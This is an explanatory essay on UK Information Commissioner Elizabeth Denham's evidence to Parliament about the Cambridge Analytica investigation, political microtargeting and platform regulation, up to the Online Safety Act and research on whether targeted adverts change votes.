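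She expected the planned audits to reveal more, including whether one person had made a mistake or the whole system was at fault. In October 2020, almost two years later, her staff still had not completed them. Eldon and Leave.EU had appealed against the assessment notices, lost, and appealed again. An organisation doesn't normally have to let the auditors in during an appeal. The Upper Tribunal dismissed the second appeals in 2021. UKIP had used the same tactic against its information notice and also lost.

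Appeals made Denham's new powers much slower in practice than they sounded in committee. A right of appeal is a fair safeguard when a regulator wants to search a political campaign's files, but the election or referendum is long over by the time the appeals end.

### What an audit could not settle

Ian Lucas, a Labour MP, asked where AIQ got the email addresses it used to target advertisements on Facebook. Addresses from Kogan's app would have linked the Facebook data to the referendum. Facebook had told the ICO, in answer to an information notice, that the addresses came from somewhere else. Denham's deputy, James Dipple-Johnstone, did not know where. He said Facebook had compared the addresses with Kogan's data and found no more matches than chance would produce.

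Lucas asked whether the ICO had checked. Dipple-Johnstone replied, "We cannot recreate how its platform operates" (Q3938). He said an audit might be possible if Facebook had kept the information. But an advertiser's email list is hashed when it is uploaded, which turns each address into a string of characters, and the lists and the hashes might not match exactly. He offered to write with the technical details. Lucas said he would like an audit (Q3940).

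Lying in an answer to an information notice is a crime, so such an answer is more reliable than a press statement. But on a question that mattered a great deal to the committee, the ICO was still relying on the company it was investigating. Even with the power to enter Facebook's offices, Denham's staff would have needed the old data and enough engineering skill to repeat the comparison, and she accepted that she would never have thousands of technologists (Q3985).

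Rebecca Pow, a Conservative MP, suggested putting an ICO officer inside Facebook permanently. Denham thought that "might be uncomfortable for both sides" and preferred the power to inspect (Q4002–4003). Denham was probably right, since an official who works alongside a company's staff every day may come to share their views.

### Witnesses who refused to talk

Kogan and Alexander Nix, the former head of Cambridge Analytica, refused to attend an interview under caution, in which investigators warn a suspect that their answers may be used as evidence. The ICO had no power to make them attend. Denham told MPs that this had frustrated her and that she might ask Parliament for a power to compel interviews (Q3909).

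The 2018 Act let her send written questions to a former employee, but lawyers can draft the answers and an investigator can't follow them up on the spot. When Jo Stevens, a Labour MP, asked whether the ICO could compel former employees of Eldon or Leave.EU to talk, Dipple-Johnstone said only that his staff asked former employees of other organisations whether they were willing to talk (Q3923).

The ICO gained the power to compel interviews more than four years after Denham left office. Section 100 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) inserts sections 148A to 148C into the 2018 Act, and they have been in force since 5 February 2026. If the ICO suspects an organisation of a breach or an offence, it can send an "interview notice" to anyone who works or used to work there, or who helped to run it. In the notice, the ICO gives a time and place and explains what it suspects. Lying in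 the interview is a crime. The person can appeal against the notice and need not attend until the appeal is over, but if the ICO explains why the matter is urgent, it can require them to attend after 24 hours.

The ICO's power to question witnesses is limited. Witnesses can withhold legal advice about data protection, and can refuse to give answers that would expose them to prosecution for most crimes outside the Data Protection Act. They must answer questions about offences under the Act, but prosecutors cannot normally use those answers against them. The ICO also cannot use an interview notice to ask about data processed for journalism, art, literature or academic work.

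The power would have covered both Nix and Kogan, because each had run a company under investigation. Kogan might have tried to rely on the academic exemption, although selling the data to a political consultancy would have made that hard. Either could have delayed by appealing. In 2018 Denham won a power for courts to order people to answer written questions in an information notice, but the new section 100 does not extend it to interviews. The penalty for staying away is a fine of up to £17.5 million, which would deter most people, though a very rich witness could still decide to pay it.

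In June 2026 the ICO said it would use the power where necessary in the most serious cases, and that its final guidance was still to come.

### The closing letter and its critics

Denham's evidence in January and November 2018 was more consistent than it sounds. In January she did not expect "a huge smoking gun" (Q349), but she was talking about how quickly campaigning had changed, and most of the Cambridge Analytica story had yet to come out. By November she was describing the "very disturbing disregard" of many organisations for voters' privacy (Q3965). Her staff had by then seized the company's servers and were working through 700 terabytes of data, which she put at about 52 billion pages.

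She set out the results in her letter of 2 October 2020. Cambridge Analytica had done a little early work on UKIP's membership data but had not otherwise been involved in the referendum. Its methods were mostly standard and built with freely available software, and some of its staff doubted their bosses' public claims. The company had advertised that it had more than 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration. Her staff also found poor security and plans to move data abroad, out of the regulator's reach.

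None of this supported the belief that Cambridge Analytica had swung the referendum, and Denham's January 2018 guess on that question held up well. Some accounts of the letter went much further. The International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) took it as clearing the company over both the referendum and the 2016 US presidential election. But Denham suspected that the American campaign had used some of Kogan's data, though she could not tell which data or where. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that pro-Brexit figures were presenting a letter of limited scope as proof that nobody had done wrong. By then Facebook, Vote Leave and Leave.EU had paid fines, and Nix had been banned for seven years from running a company.

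The complaint that Denham was too slow is stronger, because her office took about two years to notice what the press had reported about Kogan's data. Clive Efford, a Labour MP, asked whether the lack of complaints from the public reflected on her (Q3981). She answered that people seldom complain about anything so complex, and that her office had opened the investigation on its own initiative. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why nobody at the ICO followed up a newspaper story about a company with offices in London.

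The investigation then took almost three and a half years. Some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged, and her staff had to handle everything in a way that would stand up in a criminal trial. Cambridge Analytica collapsed in May 2018, before the investigation ended, and SCL Elections was already in administration when the ICO successfully prosecuted it for ignoring an enforcement notice.

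When Brennan complained about getting a letter instead of a final report, Denham replied that her office had already published three reports and that the letter was extensive (Q241). Denham (2020) wrote in the blog post *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO’s investigation* that her office, along with journalists, campaigners and parliamentarians, had revealed a world that affected many people but that few knew about.

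She was less convincing about AIQ. Brennan told her that Canada's privacy commissioner and Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, had both produced evidence that the two companies were closer than her letter suggested. In the letter, she mentions a witness who called AIQ the Canadian branch of SCL, and evidence that SCL had paid AIQ's Facebook bills directly, though AIQ said it was only a contractor. Denham said she had found no close relationship at the time of the referendum, and offered to explain the finding to the committee privately (Q244). She may well have been right, but a published report would have let others check her reasoning.

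## Her evidence on disinformation and the regulation of platforms

Denham had no authority to judge whether political messages were true. In January 2018 she told the Science and Technology Committee that her investigation of political campaigns was not looking directly at fake news or bots (accounts run by software) (Q335–336). By November she saw a partial role for her office, telling the DCMS Committee that "we are in the mix" to the extent that campaigns use personal data to deliver disinformation (Q3989).

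If a campaign sent pensioners in one town a false claim about immigration, Denham could ask where it got the data used to target them, but she could not make it withdraw the claim. She still had plenty to do, because the Electoral Commission watches campaigns only in the regulated period before a vote. In April 2019 she told the Sub-Committee on Disinformation that her office was "the only game in town" outside that period (Q23).

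### How a political advert finds a voter

Simon Hart, the Conservative MP for Carmarthen West and South Pembrokeshire, described a sales pitch from Facebook at the DCMS Committee's March 2018 hearing (Q910). The company could tell him that 4,850 people in his constituency had mentioned politics, and would show them his advertising for so many pence per "like". He said this was much cheaper than any other targeted advertising he knew of, and that he was tempted.

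To buy such an advert, an MP writes the message, chooses a place and an interest to target, and pays. Facebook uses what people have posted, liked and joined to work out which users match, then puts the advert in their feeds. It does not give the MP the users' names or tell the users why they received the advert.

Ian Lucas asked whether this was legal. Denham said it was, if the process was transparent and Facebook did not hand over its users' information (Q904). Hart then asked whether his 4,850 constituents knew that Facebook would sell access to them in this way. "I suspect they do not," she replied. She said the terms and conditions covered it somewhere in the fine print, but she wanted the companies to do more.

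A campaign can also upload a list of its supporters' email addresses to Facebook, which finds their accounts. This is called a custom audience. Facebook can then look for other users who resemble the people on the list, and these users make up a lookalike audience.

A campaign can use crudely targeted adverts to collect data for more precise targeting later. In 2018 a campaign called Mainstream Network ran Facebook adverts urging MPs to "chuck Chequers", Theresa May's plan for Brexit. James Dipple-Johnstone said his staff had identified about a thousand adverts of interest, with about a million clicks. The campaign had targeted them only by age and postcode. But users who clicked through reached a website with a button that generated an email. Whoever was behind the campaign could receive a blind copy, which would give them the user's email address (Q1–2). The screenshots he had seen contained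 no explanation of what would happen to people's data.

Facebook had by then brought in a tool that named the person responsible for a political advert. Damian Collins called it misleading, because several people might run and pay for a campaign that named only one of them. Denham agreed that this was a problem but had some sympathy for the company, which might not know who its customer was acting for. She thought there should be a legal standard for such tools and a regulator able to investigate (Q24–25).

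### Inferred data and lookalike audiences

Political parties hold facts about voters, such as names and addresses, and also guesses. A party may work out from a voter's age, street and shopping habits that she probably votes Green. Denham's office found that parties did not treat such guesses as personal data, on the grounds that they were not factual. "That view is wrong in law," she said at Q4006 of the November hearing. Data protection law covers any information that attributes a characteristic to an identifiable person, whether or not it is correct.

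Parties can still guess voters' political opinions. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets registered parties use data about people's political opinions for campaigning without consent, unless this is likely to cause substantial damage or distress. A voter can tell a party in writing to stop. So the practical effect of Denham's view was that parties had to tell voters about the guesses and show any voter who asked the guesses made about them.

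The DCMS Committee's final report of February 2019 muddled this point, saying that the law did not protect inferred data and supporting what the committee took to be an ICO recommendation to change that. Denham explained in April that no change was needed, only a clearer interpretation from her office (Q47). The committee also made a more original proposal, that privacy law should cover the models that make the inferences. A model that predicts how people vote from their age and postcode need not contain anyone's record, so data protection law may barely apply to it until a party uses it on a particular voter. Parliament has not taken up the proposal.

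Before the 2019 general election, the Conservative Party held estimates of the ethnicity of about 10 million voters, inferred from their names. Denham told MPs in January 2021 that this had been illegal and that the party had deleted the data. The exemption for political opinions does not cover ethnicity.

Denham was much less definite about lookalike audiences. Collins described a user who had deliberately kept his politics off Facebook. The company worked them out anyway and sold advertisers access to him, without telling him or letting him stop the adverts. Asked whether this was legal under the GDPR, she said that her office would have to look at it in detail, that the public was uncomfortable with the practice, and that it should be transparent (Q4018).

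Her answer is disappointing from a regulator who had been investigating this subject for a year and a half. She had some excuse, since the GDPR was less than six months old and the Irish regulator led on Facebook. But transparency would meet only half of Collins's complaint, because the user he described would know about the adverts but still get them.

Tanya O'Carroll, a human rights campaigner, sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in the High Court for refusing to stop using her data to target adverts at her. The ICO supported her argument that people have a right to object to this use of their data. Meta settled in March 2025 and agreed to stop in her case, so the court never ruled. Meta has since offered British users a paid subscription without adverts.

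### The "ethical pause"

In July 2018 Denham's report *Democracy disrupted?* called for an "ethical pause" in the political use of commercial marketing techniques. She explained in November that campaigns had adopted the methods used to sell people "holidays and shoes and cars", and that voters expected something better (Q4011). During the pause, regulators, parties and platforms would work out the rules.

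Clive Efford asked whether she meant that a party should not aim a message about schools at parents. She did not, and thought the targeting was fine if the party had obtained the data lawfully and was open about using it (Q4013). This makes the pause rather hard to define, because she wanted people to stop doing something she mostly thought they could do legally.

Rebecca Pow objected, "You are pausing, but all those other companies are just carrying on" (Q4012). Denham replied that politicians should think about stronger laws, effectively conceding the point. She had no power to order a general pause, and a party that stopped on its own would have given its rivals an advantage.

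Denham warned in April 2019 that the platforms' voluntary changes "could change tomorrow" (Q53). In November 2019, shortly before the general election, Google restricted the targeting of election adverts in Britain to age, gender and postcode, and Twitter stopped selling political adverts. Twitter began to reverse its ban in 2023, under a new owner.

### A code for campaigns

Her more practical proposal was a code of practice. In January 2018 she thought it could start as a voluntary agreement between the parties and later become a code under the GDPR (Q349). By November she wanted a statutory code for everyone in political campaigning, and said the government should make this its first step (Q4000).

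Her main reason was fairness between the parties. They had told her that they were unsure of the rules, and none of them wanted to hold back while another tested the limits. Hart also complained that rulings on campaign abuses often came many months after the vote, and Denham agreed that this was too late. With a clear code, campaigns would at least know the rules beforehand (Q55). Hart had pointed out earlier that the GDPR made this more urgent, because its stricter rules on consent would shrink the parties' email lists and push the parties towards Facebook (Q911).

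The code had an obvious gap in dealing with foreign actors. At the International Grand Committee on 27 November 2018, where legislators from nine countries questioned Denham, the Canadian MP Bob Zimmer said parties mostly follow rules because it suits them to. He worried more about a foreign actor who opens an account a week before polling day. Steve Wood, another of Denham's deputies, suggested making advertisers register and identify themselves, but admitted that some had already got round Facebook's version of this requirement (Q4288).

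Denham never got her statutory code, though ministers could have ordered one under the 2018 Act without a new bill. Her office consulted on a draft in 2019 and published the final version as guidance in March 2021. The guidance confirms that inferred data is personal data. It explains the existing law, which the ICO can enforce, but courts do not have to take the guidance into account as they would a statutory code.

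Her code for children's online services had the statutory backing she was missing elsewhere, because Parliament had required it in the 2018 Act. She told MPs in April 2019 that the code would call for high privacy settings and for location tracking to be turned off, and that she could not see how features that nudge children to stay online could be in their interests (Q57). The code took effect in September 2020, with a year for companies to adapt, and several large platforms changed their settings for teenagers.

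Lucas thought the government was avoiding the subject of campaigns because of the controversy over the referendum. Denham would not comment on that and blamed a lack of parliamentary time (Q45–46). Lucas's explanation seems more likely because ministers did not need a bill, though a code that binds every party is awkward for any party in power.

### A regulator that checks systems

In September 2018, the Lords Select Committee on Communications asked Denham how to regulate the internet. She said it was not the Wild West, because a good deal of law already applied. She wanted Parliament to list the harms, see which regulators covered them, find the gaps, and only then decide whether to create a new body (Q113).

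She named two gaps at Q121. The first was that illegal material stayed online and the companies were "judge and jury" on whether to remove it. The second was that nobody was responsible for material that was legal but distressing, such as some kinds of harassment. For the second gap, she suggested an ombudsman or intermediary, backed by codes of conduct and an independent regulator.

By November Denham had a fuller proposal. She rejected self-regulation, saying "That ship has sailed" (Q3999). She wanted Parliament to set the objectives, and a regulator to write a code and check whether each platform's systems met it. For example, the regulator might ask Facebook how many fake accounts it finds and how quickly it deals with complaints. It would not rule on each post, because a regulator who took every complaint would face millions (Q4289). When Giles Watling suggested that this left the work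 to the companies, Denham answered that the regulator would be a backstop, making sure that they met standards set in law (Q4290).

Denham suggested a "hybrid model" in which the ICO would share the work with Ofcom (Q3991). Her office knew the platforms and how they used data, while Ofcom had experience of judging content. Facebook had admitted that posts just short of hate speech tend to spread further because they provoke people, and the Canadian MP Nathaniel Erskine-Smith asked whether the ICO could audit the algorithm responsible. Denham said her office would audit algorithms for bias and for their use of personal data, but that the delivery of content was "not right in our space" (Q4301). This split would be awkward because the algorithm uses personal data to choose the content, so two regulators would have to examine the same software for different reasons.

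Freedom of speech was the greatest difficulty, and Denham did not claim to have solved it. Watling called it a minefield and she agreed. Her office had spent years weighing privacy against free expression in cases where people asked Google to remove links about them (Q3992–3993). But those cases each concern one person and one set of links, so they are a poor guide to what a platform should do about a false rumour that thousands of people are sharing. Wood suggested using citizens' juries to find out what the public would accept (Q4292). Privacy International, in *PI calls for urgent action following UK Parliament 'fake news' report*, argued for limits on the exploitation of data rather than measures that might restrict expression. That approach would have kept the state out of judging speech, and the ICO already had most of the powers it required.

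Watling asked about the committee's idea of a levy on technology companies. Denham thought it "a fine idea", particularly to pay for teaching people how to navigate the internet, but left ministers to decide who should get the proceeds (Q3987).

### From the committee's report to the Online Safety Act

In its final report, the DCMS Committee adopted much of this. It called for a compulsory code of ethics, an independent regulator with power to inspect algorithms, large fines, and a levy to fund the new system and more work by the ICO. Unlike Denham, it wanted the regulator to take up complaints from the public. It also wanted the code to set out what was acceptable on social media, which would have involved the regulator more in judging content.

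In April 2019 the government published its Online Harms White Paper, which proposed a legal duty of care for platforms and a regulator to enforce it. The next month, the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee announced that ministers had accepted most of its recommendations on social media regulation.

Denham thought the White Paper was a good start, but was "surprised and disappointed" that it did not cover electoral interference and political advertising (Q31). She had raised both with ministers beforehand. She also objected that it put data protection "in a box", as though a regulator could deal with harmful content separately from the data used to deliver it (Q28).

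The regulatory system in the Online Safety Act 2023 works much like her model. Ofcom writes codes and checks platforms' systems, including how their algorithms spread illegal content. It does not rule on individual complaints, although approved organisations can bring it evidence of wider problems. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The industry funds its regulator through fees on the largest companies, but the money goes to Ofcom, not the ICO. Ofcom is the sole regulator under the Act, though it must consult the ICO on its codes.

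The Act does much less about disinformation. In November 2022 the government dropped its planned duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults, after critics said they would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. The Act covers false content aimed at adults mainly when it is criminal, as when a foreign state interferes in an election or someone sends a message they know to be false to cause serious harm. In July 2025 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that, even if fully in force, the Act would have made little difference to the misleading posts that helped fuel the riots of summer 2024.

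### Political adverts since her evidence

Denham told the Lords in 2018 that everyone, including Facebook, Twitter and Google, agreed that political adverts should show where they came from (Q119). The Elections Act 2022 made this a legal requirement. Since November 2023, paid online political adverts have had to name their promoter and anyone the promoter is acting for, at any time of year. But they don't have to explain why a particular voter is seeing them, which was the part of transparency Denham cared about most.

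Britain has not gone further. The government's July 2025 election strategy and the 2026 Representation of the People Bill concentrated on votes at 16, donations and enforcement.

The European Union has tried something much closer to what she wanted. Since October 2025 its rules have required political adverts to carry a label and an explanation of any targeting. Campaigns can target people online only with data collected from those people, and only if they have specifically agreed to its use for political advertising. The rules also ban profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or ethnicity. In response, Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU. That ends paid political microtargeting on their services, but it also deprives small parties and new candidates of a cheap way to reach voters. Politicians' ordinary posts continue, and the platforms' algorithms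 still determine who sees them.

### Whether microtargeting changes votes

Hart asked Denham in April 2019 for evidence that any of this "dodgy activity" worked, since he suspected that most voters saw through it. She said there was no evidence that it had changed how people voted or whether they turned out. She argued that the tools would improve, and that people needed to be able to trust that nobody was manipulating them (Q56).

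Researchers have since run large experiments, mostly in the United States. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment on about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users. Randomly chosen users saw no political adverts in their feeds for the six weeks before the vote. Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on turnout, views of the candidates or political knowledge.

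That experiment tested all political adverts together, so a few very effective ones could be lost in the average. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested targeting itself. They used survey experiments to learn which message worked best on which kind of person, then tested messages chosen that way on new people. In one study the targeted messages were at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives. However, most of the advantage came from one of the two policies tested, and matching messages to more than one personal characteristic added nothing, so a campaign that already knows somebody's party may gain little from other personal data.

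In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4, then a leading AI model, write political messages for 8,587 people and tailor some of the messages to the reader's personal details. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Newer models may be better at tailoring.

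Hart's scepticism looks about right so far, although an effect too small for these experiments to detect could still decide a very close election. Denham's case for transparency does not depend on a large effect. The 4,850 people in Hart's constituency had a reasonable claim to know what Facebook was selling, even if the adverts would not have changed any votes.
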